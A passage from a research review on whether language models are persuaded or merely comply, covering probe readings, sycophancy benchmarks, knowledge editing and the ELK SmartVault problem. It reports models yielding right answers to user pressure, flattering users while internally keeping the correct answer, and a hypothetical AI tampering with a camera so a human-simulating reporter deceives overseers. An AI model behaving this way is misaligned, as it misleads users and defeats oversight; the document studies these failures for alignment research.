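The internal reading and the answers moved together, so these are not unexpressed updates. They appear to be ordinary changes of belief. The chakras conversation is better evidence than the consciousness one, because the answer key for the consciousness questions treats as fact the disputable claim that Gemma has no subjective experience.

The reversal appeared in roughly the first layers where the probe could detect factuality reliably, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted in later ones. The researchers had chosen their main layer partly for how well the probe worked there on generic questions in these same conversations, which favours stable results on such questions. But the contrast between generic and topical questions held across the layers, so that choice is unlikely to have produced it.

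The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Using another method to find the truth direction did not solve the problem. This method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent readings to a question's two possible answers. After a conversation, it often scored below chance on topical questions and sometimes on generic ones.

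The reading reversed whether or not Gemma had written the replies. When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma reply for itself, they saw a similar reversal.

### Arguments, self-criticism and stories

Lampinen and colleagues next used a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the probe's reading alternated with the speaker, supporting the claim of consciousness while Gemma processed one side's messages and the denial while it processed the other's.

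A single exchange could also undo part of a long drift. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message that told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its responses, then a reply that criticised those responses. The margin for chakras questions rose substantially but stayed negative.

The margin for generic questions fell after the same exchange, while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8 percent. This looks like an unexpressed update, but nothing in the exchange was relevant to generic questions such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that acting out self-criticism may make the model less confident in general.

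Stories had much less effect. In two other conversations, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did. Having a claim in the context is therefore not enough to reverse the probe's reading of it.

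### Steering that changes its effect

The probe reads activations after the answer has appeared, so those activations cannot have caused the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a separate direction for a steering test, using activations at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes".

With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely. So a steering vector that works in one long conversation may do the opposite in another. Researchers who use steering to show that a representation matters therefore need to test it in the context their claims cover. This direction comes from a different token than the factuality direction, so the test does not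 establish whether the factuality direction affects Gemma's answers.

### Three readings of a flip

A flip could mean that Gemma has come to believe the claims about chakras. It could also mean that Gemma is playing a role and the direction tracks which answers fit that role. Or the direction may never have tracked truth, only something that coincided with truth in the training prompts. The last two explanations overlap, since a direction that tracks a role does not strictly track truth. But the direction could also track something unrelated to roles, such as how familiar a claim has become.

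Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation. They point to the swings during the argument and to the similar results from replayed conversations and ones Gemma generated itself. The replays are weak evidence, because a model could change its beliefs in response to a text no matter who wrote it. The swings are better evidence, but a model persuaded by whichever argument came last would also produce them. A cleaner test would keep the whole argument fixed and vary only which of the two speakers Gemma answers as. Role play would explain the reading if it changed with the speaker, while the arguments would be the more likely cause if it stayed the same.

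Independent evidence suggests that a model's role can change this quickly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models act out hundreds of characters and found a direction that separates their default assistant persona from the rest. Coding and writing conversations kept the models near the assistant end, while discussions of AI self-awareness moved them away. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10 percent of that in how far it had moved since the previous reply. So a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said, which fits both the swings and the partial recovery after self-criticism.

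Lu and colleagues were also able to keep activations from drifting too far from the assistant end. Doing this during the chakras conversation would test the role-play explanation directly. If the reading reverses because Gemma leaves its usual role, keeping it in that role should prevent the reversal. After that conversation, Gemma scored 63.3 percent on questions about its own identity and 95.0 percent on generic facts, which also suggests that its role had changed.

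Role play does not always change a truth probe's reading, however. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They measured whether the model represented as true claims that the figures believed but that are now known to be false. Prompting made the model adopt the figure's identity every time, but it barely changed what the model represented as true.

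The table compares three kinds of training, whose effects differed in depth. The shift column uses a scale where 0 is the model's average reading for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. The other columns show how often the model defended a false claim after the user replied that many experts disagree, and how often it relied on the claim when answering a related question.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
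|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Its row covers different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two rows. But the probe, the challenge and the related question all distinguish shallow imitation from something closer to a changed belief. Applying the same tests to Gemma after the chakras conversation would help show whether it was role-playing or had changed its belief. If its belief had changed, it should defend the claims and reason from them even after the user ends the role play.

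The role-play explanation doesn't easily account for why historical personas had only a small effect when Gemma's readings reversed completely. Personas may have had less effect because they, like stories, attribute the claims to someone else, whereas in the chakras conversation the assistant makes the claims in its own name. The story about a conscious model called Gemma moved the readings more than the one about the sun, which fits this idea, but two stories are too few to test it.

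### Whether the direction ever meant "true"

Training on opposite-day prompts rules out only the simplest form of this explanation, in which the direction tracks the expected answer everywhere. A direction that works under one unusual prompt may still fail under another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. The probes worked well across all five, but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers and on statements made after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest.

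A probe trained on all these settings together did well on every one, so a probe that does poorly in a new setting may have found the wrong direction even though a general one exists. The equivalent test for Gemma would be to train a probe on many role-play conversations, with answers labeled by real-world truth, and try it on a conversation and topic left out of training. If this probe still ranked the factual answers first, the original reversal would be due to a fault in the first probe, and the model would have kept the information throughout.

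Even then, the model might not use that information. Ying and colleagues found that steering the model along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while steering it along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened that preference. So even a direction that tracks truth in every context might not be an internal belief.

Validating a probe on ordinary examples also does not show that it has found the right direction. Jayabahu gave the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts and compared a probe retrained for one of them with a probe trained on a reference prompt and kept fixed. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986.

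### What a changed or steady reading can show

Suppose a probe's reading is $r = c \cdot b$, where $b$ is how strongly the model leans toward a claim and $c$ describes how the probe's direction relates to that lean in the current context. $c$ is 1 in the context where researchers trained the probe. A conversation can change $b$, $c$ or both.

| After the conversation | $c$ | $b$ | Reading $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
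| Nothing has changed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The belief has reversed | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| The direction has reversed | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Both have reversed | −1 | −2 | 2 |

A probe's reading can change while the model's belief stays the same, if the conversation has reversed the direction that the probe measures. If the model's answer also stays the same, this will look like an unexpressed update. When the belief and the direction both reverse, the reading can stay steady even though the belief has changed. If the answer changes too, researchers may report that the model was only complying when it had in fact been persuaded.

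Real changes will rarely be a complete switch from 1 to −1. Adarsh and colleagues measured a partial turn of the truth direction, which would correspond to a smaller $c$. A probe's reading may also track something other than belief, as Tran's probe tracked the answer the model kept.

The relation between the direction and the belief can evidently differ between topics within one conversation. In Gemma, the probe's generic readings held while those about chakras reversed, so checking that it still ranked well-known facts correctly in the same conversation would have missed the reversal. Better control questions would concern the same topic but have answers that neither the arguments nor the role gives any reason to revise, such as which language the word "chakra" comes from.

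### What answers and actions show on their own

Stated answers can be measured without a probe, and they also change a great deal as a conversation grows. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured this by asking models for their position, having them talk or read, and asking again. In debates and persuasion, two models discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. In the reading task, a model read long political texts, and in the research task it searched for material on the same subjects. The models also did tasks in which their actions implied a position, such as admitting or refusing an applicant at a border. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

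| Model and activity | Stated position | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5, persuasion with facts | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion with facts | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

The two models had started out disagreeing on the safety questions, so there was more room for change than in an average conversation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated positions within the first few rounds of persuasion, while their actions kept changing as it continued. Claude's actions changed more often than its words, and so did GPT-5's after research. These mismatches could be belief updates that the models didn't express. But the two measures used different questions, and some answers change by chance when researchers ask twice, so GPT-5's small gap after research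 is weak evidence of an unexpressed update.

These figures also don't show what caused the changes. To test whether particular facts were responsible, the researchers hid the 200 sentences in the political texts that were most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed its position in 90 percent of cases after reading conservative material. The researchers concluded that a text's overall framing matters more than the facts it contains. But Grok's rate was also 90 percent when it read only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text was enough to produce that rate. Its answers would look the same whether the arguments persuaded it or it picked up a political stance and answered to match.

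## Telling genuine persuasion from compliance

A persuaded model and a compliant one can give the same answer, so the difference has to show in what caused the change and in what follows from it. The case that someone has persuaded a model is strong if four conditions hold:

- Reasons or evidence caused the change, and the same pressure without them would not have.
- The new answer appears however the question is put, and not only in replies to the person who argued for it.
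- The model relies on the new claim in related inferences.
- The change is as hard to reverse as its grounds warrant. A belief that rests on one weak argument should yield to a better one, while a belief that rests on a lot of evidence should survive a stray remark.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard, counting a context as persuasive if it can alter the model's answer. Its score measures how far the context moves the model's probabilities toward a chosen target. One of the paper's examples, "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog", can move the answer as well as any argument could. The score includes this kind of influence, though we wouldn't normally say that an instruction to pretend had persuaded the model of anything.

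*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, but gave in once the user had made the exchange a matter of trust between them. Trust between a user and a model is not evidence about the shape of the Earth, so this change fails the first condition for persuasion as defined here, regardless of what happened in the model's activations.

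The same paper calls a belief central to the extent that other beliefs and inferences depend on it. Navigation, time zones and astronomy all presuppose a round Earth, so a model that had really come to believe the Earth is flat would need a new explanation for why it is night in Tokyo when it is noon in London. If it still explains this with a rotating globe, little has changed beyond its answer about the Earth's shape.

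Drawing the right inferences from a claim does not show that a model believes it, because a model can do the same with a claim it only supposes. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) takes this distinction from Hume, who held that we can reason within a hypothesis without believing it. For example, a model playing a flat-Earther could rework its explanation of time zones to fit a flat Earth. Probes cannot replace these tests of inference, since role play can change internal readings, and it is unsettled whether a model that gives in to a user still registers the error.

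Readers can rarely tell from a conversation's transcript why an agent changed its position. *Belief Engine*, by Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, mentions evidence, anchoring, role drift, echoing and a changed prompt as possible causes. Their system adds a separate layer that extracts the arguments and updates the agent's position by an explicit rule. This makes each change traceable, but the recorded belief is the added layer's, not the language model's.

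### Asking the question again

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, checked whether a change in a model's answer also appeared when they asked the question separately. They gave six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and implicit hate speech. A user then argued for the wrong answer in up to four messages. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again in a prompt with no persuasion, and recorded whether "yes" or "no" was the more probable first word. They left this check out of the conversation history so it would not affect later turns.

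On the general questions, GPT-4o-mini kept 84.0 percent of its initially correct answers through all four messages, Llama-3.3-70B kept 45.3 percent and Llama-3.2-3B kept 4.3 percent. On the medical questions, the figures were 42.9, 12.7 and 1.5 percent.

The separate check can expose compliance. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "No" when asked whether smoking, diabetes and similar factors raise heart attack risk equally in women and men. After a message about a family grieving for a mother or sister, the model told the user "Yes" and praised the user's perspective, but the check still returned "No". The check returned "Yes" only after another emotional appeal.

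The check also removes an ambiguity. When a user said that the film *The Terminal* was not based on a true story, the model replied "No" and then described the true story behind it. This "No" could have meant that the model thought the user was wrong, rather than that it agreed. In the check, the model kept its original answer until the fourth message.

The persuasive messages must have stayed in the context during the check, although Huang and colleagues describe the check as independent and "without persuasion context". Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$ with probability $p_\theta(a \mid q)$, and with probability $p_\theta(a \mid c, q)$ when a persuasive conversation $c$ precedes the question. The conversation does not alter $\theta$, so deleting $c$ restores $p_\theta(a \mid q)$ exactly. If the models had seen only the question, every model would have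 repeated its original answer, and all the figures above would be 100 percent. Huang and colleagues also say elsewhere that each experiment was a single continuous conversation. The check therefore removes only the need to reply to the user's latest message.

The experiment therefore does not show that a change outlasts the arguments. The researchers asked the question a final time after the fourth message and found no further changes, but the model was reading almost the same text as in the previous check, so there was little reason to expect any.

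For a model whose weights stay fixed, a better test of persuasion than clearing the context is to keep the arguments there and change who is asking, the format of the question, or whether the prompt reveals what the user wants to hear. Clearing the context would be unfair because a person who forgot an argument might also lose the belief that rested on it, however good the argument was.

The check also can't identify the cause of a change. In the basic version of the experiment, the first message only asserted the false claim ("I believe ..."), and any arguments came later. When the models also had to state their confidence, 61.8 percent of all changes in this version followed that first message, before the model had read any arguments. The share was 82.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and 19.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Nearly half of GPT-4o-mini's changes followed the second message, the first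 that could contain an argument, which makes persuasion a more plausible explanation for that model. But GPT-4o had invented the arguments, with made-up experts and statistics, so a model that trusted them may have responded sensibly to bad evidence.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to resist persuasion. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 60.1 to 98.6 percent. Each training example shows the model naming the user's rhetorical technique, rejecting it as factual evidence and repeating its answer. One example asks whether the Golden State Warriors are from San Francisco. The user correctly points out that the team began in Philadelphia in 1946 and moved to San Francisco in 1962, and the model is trained to dismiss this as repetition. The researchers checked that the fine-tuned models still answered most questions correctly when nobody argued with them, but not whether they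 still accepted valid corrections.

### Pressure without evidence, and evidence without pressure

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured what that kind of training can cost. They start with the model's unaided answer and then send one of two kinds of message. If the answer was right, the user proposes a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right answer. The two rates are

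$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{right answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{answers right at first}}$$

$$R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{answers wrong at first}}$$

A model open to persuasion but not to pressure would have a low $R_{\text{yield}}$ and a high $R_{\text{update}}$. The table shows average percentages over four datasets covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics. In the last column, the user presented the same note as an opinion ("I think ...").

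| Model | Yielded to pressure | Updated on a note | Updated on the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Both Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones after reading evidence. This comparison is not quite fair, because the two rates come from different questions, and a model may hold its right answers more or less firmly than its wrong ones. In the last two columns, which are easier to compare, the same information had 7 to 15 points less effect when presented as the user's opinion than as a reference note. Pure deference to the user would produce the opposite pattern. Jhang's models also discounted hearsay.

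Ma and colleagues next trained the models on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one. In one set of pairs, the preferred response kept a right answer under pressure, and in another it updated on evidence. A joint version used both sets. The table gives some of the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions, in percentage points.

| Training | Questions | Yielding | Updating on a note |
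|---|---|---|---|
| Against pressure | Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Against pressure | Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Toward evidence | Mathematics | +11.7 | +15.0 |
| Joint | Obscure facts | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Joint | Mathematics | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, training the model against sycophancy prevented more warranted changes than unwarranted ones. Joint training helped, but it did not improve the rates of both kinds of change on every dataset. It fell short on one of the four datasets each for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, two for Llama-3.2-3B, and three for Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training.

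The results on obscure facts show that the trade-off can be avoided. Whether a result shows a trade-off also depends partly on what counts as one. Ma and colleagues report a trade-off for Llama-3.1-8B on three of the four datasets after training it to resist pressure. On one of those three, yielding fell by 26.6 points, and the only drawback was a 3.0-point fall in updating on the user's opinion.

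The largest loss in measured updating may also have occurred because training made the model less likely to switch answers whenever it was challenged. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 91.2 percent of its right answers on the fact-checking questions when challenged. These questions have only a few possible verdicts, so a model that switches after any reply will often move from a wrong verdict to the right one, whatever the reply contains. Training that stops this habit would lower measured updating even if the model had never used the notes. Researchers could test this by challenging models that had answered wrongly without giving them evidence, then counting only the additional corrections made when evidence is included.

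Even those extra corrections might not be persuasion, because a note that names Max Bruch as the composer of a violin concerto also supplies an answer the model can simply copy. Still, Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both yielding and updating, and that the steering directions for the two are positively aligned. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that removing weights that supported sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

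### Comparing the shift with Bayes' rule

Right and wrong answers are no guide when a question has no agreed answer, or when the evidence should move a belief only part of the way. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare a model's shift with the one that its own probabilities imply. They ask the model for its prior probability of an outcome $X$, and for the probability of some evidence $E$ if $X$ is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to report after seeing the evidence:

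$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 0.40 chance of ending in agreement. It assigns a concession a probability of 0.60 if the two sides are going to agree and 0.30 if they are not. After a concession, it should report a probability of agreement of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 0.57.

Atwell and colleagues ask for the probability after the evidence in three ways. One prompt mentions nobody's opinion, another says that a named third party believes $X$ will happen, and in the last the user says "I believe" it. The third party is there because an opinion can itself be evidence. If the model moves further for the user than for a stranger with the same opinion, the additional movement is a sign of sycophancy. They measure it in log-odds:

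$$\log\frac{P_{\text{user}}}{1-P_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{P_{\text{third}}}{1-P_{\text{third}}}$$

If the model in the example reports 0.65 for the third party and 0.80 for the user, the difference in log-odds is 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77. The table gives average shifts across forecasts of how conversations end, moral judgements, and judgements of what is acceptable in different countries.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when it is the user's |
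|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 50 percent, the further shift when the opinion is the user's rather than a third party's would take Llama-3.2-3B to 65 percent and GPT-4o-mini only to 52. GPT-4o-mini does shift when someone states an opinion, but it hardly matters who that person is. Without the third party for comparison, its whole shift of 0.40 would have been attributed to sycophancy. The control isn't perfect, since a user may know more about the situation than a stranger identified only by a first name.

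The other half of the method measures whether the user's opinion moves the model closer to $P^*$ or further away, using the root mean square error over all cases. When the model had already moved too far on the evidence alone, the opinion increased GPT-4o-mini's error by 0.097. When the model had moved too little, the opinion reduced the error by 0.104. Pressure can therefore produce a belief of exactly the right strength, which Atwell and colleagues call being right for the wrong reason.

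This error measure has two weaknesses. $P^*$ accounts for the evidence but not the opinion, so a model that sensibly gives the user's opinion a little weight looks less rational. Each model's probabilities are also inconsistent with one another even when nobody offers an opinion, with errors ranging from 0.197 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.454 for Mistral-7B, out of a maximum of 1. Because the benchmark is so noisy, a single conversation provides little evidence, though averages over many cases can be informative.

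Atwell and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own most consistent probabilities. The further shift when the opinion was the user's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the shift for a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model had become much more responsive to opinions in general while losing most of its preference for the user's, so the drop in the further shift doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning cured sycophancy.

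All of this concerns the probabilities that models report. Atwell and colleagues explicitly make no assumption about internal states, so a model could pass their test even if its internal belief never changed.

### How much evidence it takes to change the answer back

*Same Answer, Different Future* measures evidence weight, or how much evidence it takes to move a belief, with coins, where the right weight has an exact value. An observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should predict heads on the next toss with probability

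$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

After 1 head in 2 tosses, the prediction is 2/4, and after 20 heads in 40 it is 21/42, so both observers say 0.5. Now let both see 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads:

$$\frac{1+12+1}{2+16+2} = 0.70 \qquad\qquad \frac{20+12+1}{40+16+2} \approx 0.57$$

The new tosses move the observer who had seen little much further than the one who had seen a lot. The researchers express weight as a number of observations. They show a model earlier evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads and then $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$ of heads, and fit

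$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

Here $a$ is how much the old evidence still counts, $S$ is how much the new evidence counts, and $w$ is the weight of the old evidence, measured in tosses. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82, so $w$ is 64, the correct value. A model with $a = 0.5$ and $S = 0.4$ would give the same 64 tosses the weight of only 20.

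Nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, received the same 64 coin tosses in two forms. A record listed every outcome in order, and a summary stated only the number of heads and tails. Both forms give an ideal observer the same evidence. Depending on the model, the 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. In three of the models, the weight also depended on whether the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next one.

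| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

If these models can't weigh a list of coin tosses consistently, they probably can't weigh an argument consistently either. The fourth condition for persuasion requires that how firmly a model holds a belief match the strength of its grounds. Here, that match depends on how the text presents the grounds and how someone asks the question.

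Two other ways of setting a belief in these experiments look more like compliance. In one, the prompt instructed the model to assume a particular probability of heads, in the strongest version regardless of any observations. When asked about the next hundred tosses, no model revised the figure, however the new tosses came out. But four models did revise it when asked about the next toss, so holding firm against all evidence is an unreliable sign that a model is following an instruction.

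In the other, the researchers steered the model by adding the difference between activations for mostly-heads and mostly-tails records once, at the end of a record. The prediction changed as if the model had seen different tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new tosses then undid most of the change, leaving at most 12 and 24 percent of the steered difference, respectively. When the difference came from a real record, 42 and 43 percent remained. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the steered answer in place, so the evidence in the new tosses removed it, not the extra text. The answer right after steering therefore didn't show how poorly the change would hold up against new evidence.

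Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 40 percent of the steered difference, more than the 29 percent it kept from a real record. This might be because most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, but it is the only model of that kind in the steering experiment.

The researchers propose that models work out the weight of a belief each time from the text they can still read, rather than storing a count of the evidence behind it. Steering leaves no such text, so there is little to weigh against the new tosses. The best support came when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

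This matters in long conversations, where software often replaces earlier messages with a summary. The summary may record that the user convinced the assistant of something but omit the arguments. The model could then drop a well-supported conclusion at the first objection, or keep a poorly supported one for too long. The coin experiments don't show which is more likely for ordinary claims. Nobody knows exactly how much weight most arguments deserve, but a model should still need more evidence to give up a conclusion based on three independent studies than one based on a user's remark.

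### Changes written into the weights

Nothing discussed so far changes the model's weights. Knowledge editing changes them directly so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question without retraining. The change can therefore persist in a new conversation, so asking the question again there becomes a real test of whether the edit lasted.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested three editing methods on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 facts. For example, the model originally answered that "Aubert" discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit was meant to change this answer to "John Russell Hind". After the edits, they had the model write its answer freely in one test. In the other, they asked it to rely on its own memory and choose from a list that included both the old and new answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model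 gave the new answer in each test.

| Editing method | Wrote the new answer | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for cases in which a model writes the new answer but does not choose it from a list of options. RLEdit shows this most clearly. When the model wrote freely, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, yet the model chose it from the list less than half the time. Even a very large shift in output probabilities can be limited to one way of asking the question.

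They call the problem pervasive, but AlphaEdit did about equally well on both measures. However, it disturbed the answers to unrelated questions more than the other methods did, and the model's scores on general benchmarks fell as the number of edits grew.

If an edited model doesn't choose the new answer, that does not prove its old belief is intact. The edit may have tied the new answer to the wording of the question, so a list of options does not trigger it. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the models also chose "uncertain" more often when it was an option, which suggests that these methods weakened the old association without replacing it.

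Gu and colleagues also tested how firmly an edit holds by adding text to the prompt. After AlphaEdit, the most effective of the three edits, the model gave the new answer 79.4 percent of the time. Adding text that supported the old answer cut this to 5.9 percent, below the unedited model's 14.0 percent with the same text. Text supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's share to 88.5 percent, higher than any of the edits achieved alone.

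When the researchers used AlphaEdit to edit in a false answer and then restore the true one, the share of true answers recovered only to 56.8 percent, below the original 79.4 percent. So the order in which a model acquires information can matter even when the final instruction is the same.

None of this tests whether an edit spreads to related inferences. *Same Answer, Different Future* cites 2024 work by Cohen and colleagues, who found that editing a fact often fails to change the facts that depend on it. Sturgeon and colleagues used a question about a related topic to separate shallow character training from deeper kinds, and that approach would also suit edited models.

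### What each test rules out

The tests fail in different ways, so passing several of them on the same change of answer would be much stronger evidence of persuasion than passing only one.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask separately, with the arguments still in the context | Agreement that appears only in replies to the user | Whether arguments or pressure caused the change |
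| Ask in an empty context, after changing the weights | A change that depends on text in the prompt | Whether the change appears in other formats; with fixed weights, the test says nothing |
| Compare bare pressure with evidence | A habit of switching whenever challenged | Whether the model weighed the evidence or copied the answer from it |
| Attribute the user's opinion to a third party | Special deference to the user | Whether the model gives opinions in general too much credit |
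| Compare the shift with Bayes' rule | A shift much larger or smaller than the model's own probabilities imply | Whether those probabilities are sensible, and whether pressure produced the right shift by accident |
| Add further evidence | An answer that is far too easy or too hard to reverse | Whether the result would hold for another question or another form of the same evidence |
| Switch from free writing to a list of options | A new answer tied to one format | Whether related beliefs have changed |
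| Ask about claims that depend on the new one | An isolated change of answer | Whether the model believes the claim, supposes it or is playing a role |

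## What the gap means for eliciting latent knowledge

Most tests of persuasion need someone who knows the right answer or can judge the evidence. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows, is hardest when there is no such person. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond.

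The system contains a predictor that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera in a way that leaves the footage looking fine. But the predictor can forecast that footage correctly only if it takes the tampering into account, so its internal computation should contain what people need to know.

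Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on scenarios they understand, such as ones where a weak AI system acts and any tampering is obvious. They would hope it also answers honestly in scenarios they don't understand.

This training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is in the vault. But the training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

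When people label the training scenarios correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when tampering would fool a person, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Labelling errors give the simulator a lower training loss than the translator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenarios, a perfect direct translator's answers differ from those 50 labels, while a perfect human simulator's answers match all 10,000.

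Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible case where it fails. They do not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal based on pairs of worlds. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, so the footage is identical. The proposal rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening, which would penalise a pure human simulator because it gives the same answers in both worlds. But a reporter might earn the reward even with false answers, as long as they varied with any difference between the predictor's internal states in the two worlds.

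### Sycophancy as a small test case

A reporter can improve on a model's stated answers only if the model's activations contain knowledge that those answers leave out. Probes recovered the correct sum from Gemma 2 2B's activations when its answer was wrong, which is evidence that activations sometimes contain such knowledge.

A language model's activations contain information besides its beliefs, including what the user asserted, which answer the prompt calls for and how hard the question is. Extracting a belief therefore requires knowing which signal represents it, because a signal that differs from the stated answer may represent something else.

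Sycophancy is a small version of the problem. In the helium example, a direct translator should report helium if the model still represents it as correct, whereas a reporter that had learned to repeat what the user believes would report hydrogen. Researchers can train a probe on conversations without pressure, apply it to conversations where the model gave in, and compare its output with the known answer.

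Existing probes often fail this kind of test. Ying and colleagues' probes and Jayabahu's failed until the training data included cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. This remedy requires labels for the cases where the model's answer is misleading. Researchers have those labels for helium but would not have them for the SmartVault.

Sycophancy is also an easier case because the user states the false belief, so researchers know which competing signal to rule out. They wouldn't know what to look for with an undetected camera hack.

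Sycophancy is the easy version of the problem because people can supply the labels. Even here, there may be no suppressed answer to recover, because the user's claim may have redirected the model before it retrieved one. A method that fails on sycophancy is a poor candidate for the hard case, where people can't supply the labels, but success on sycophancy doesn't show that a method will work there.

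### Facts that models recognise but almost never write

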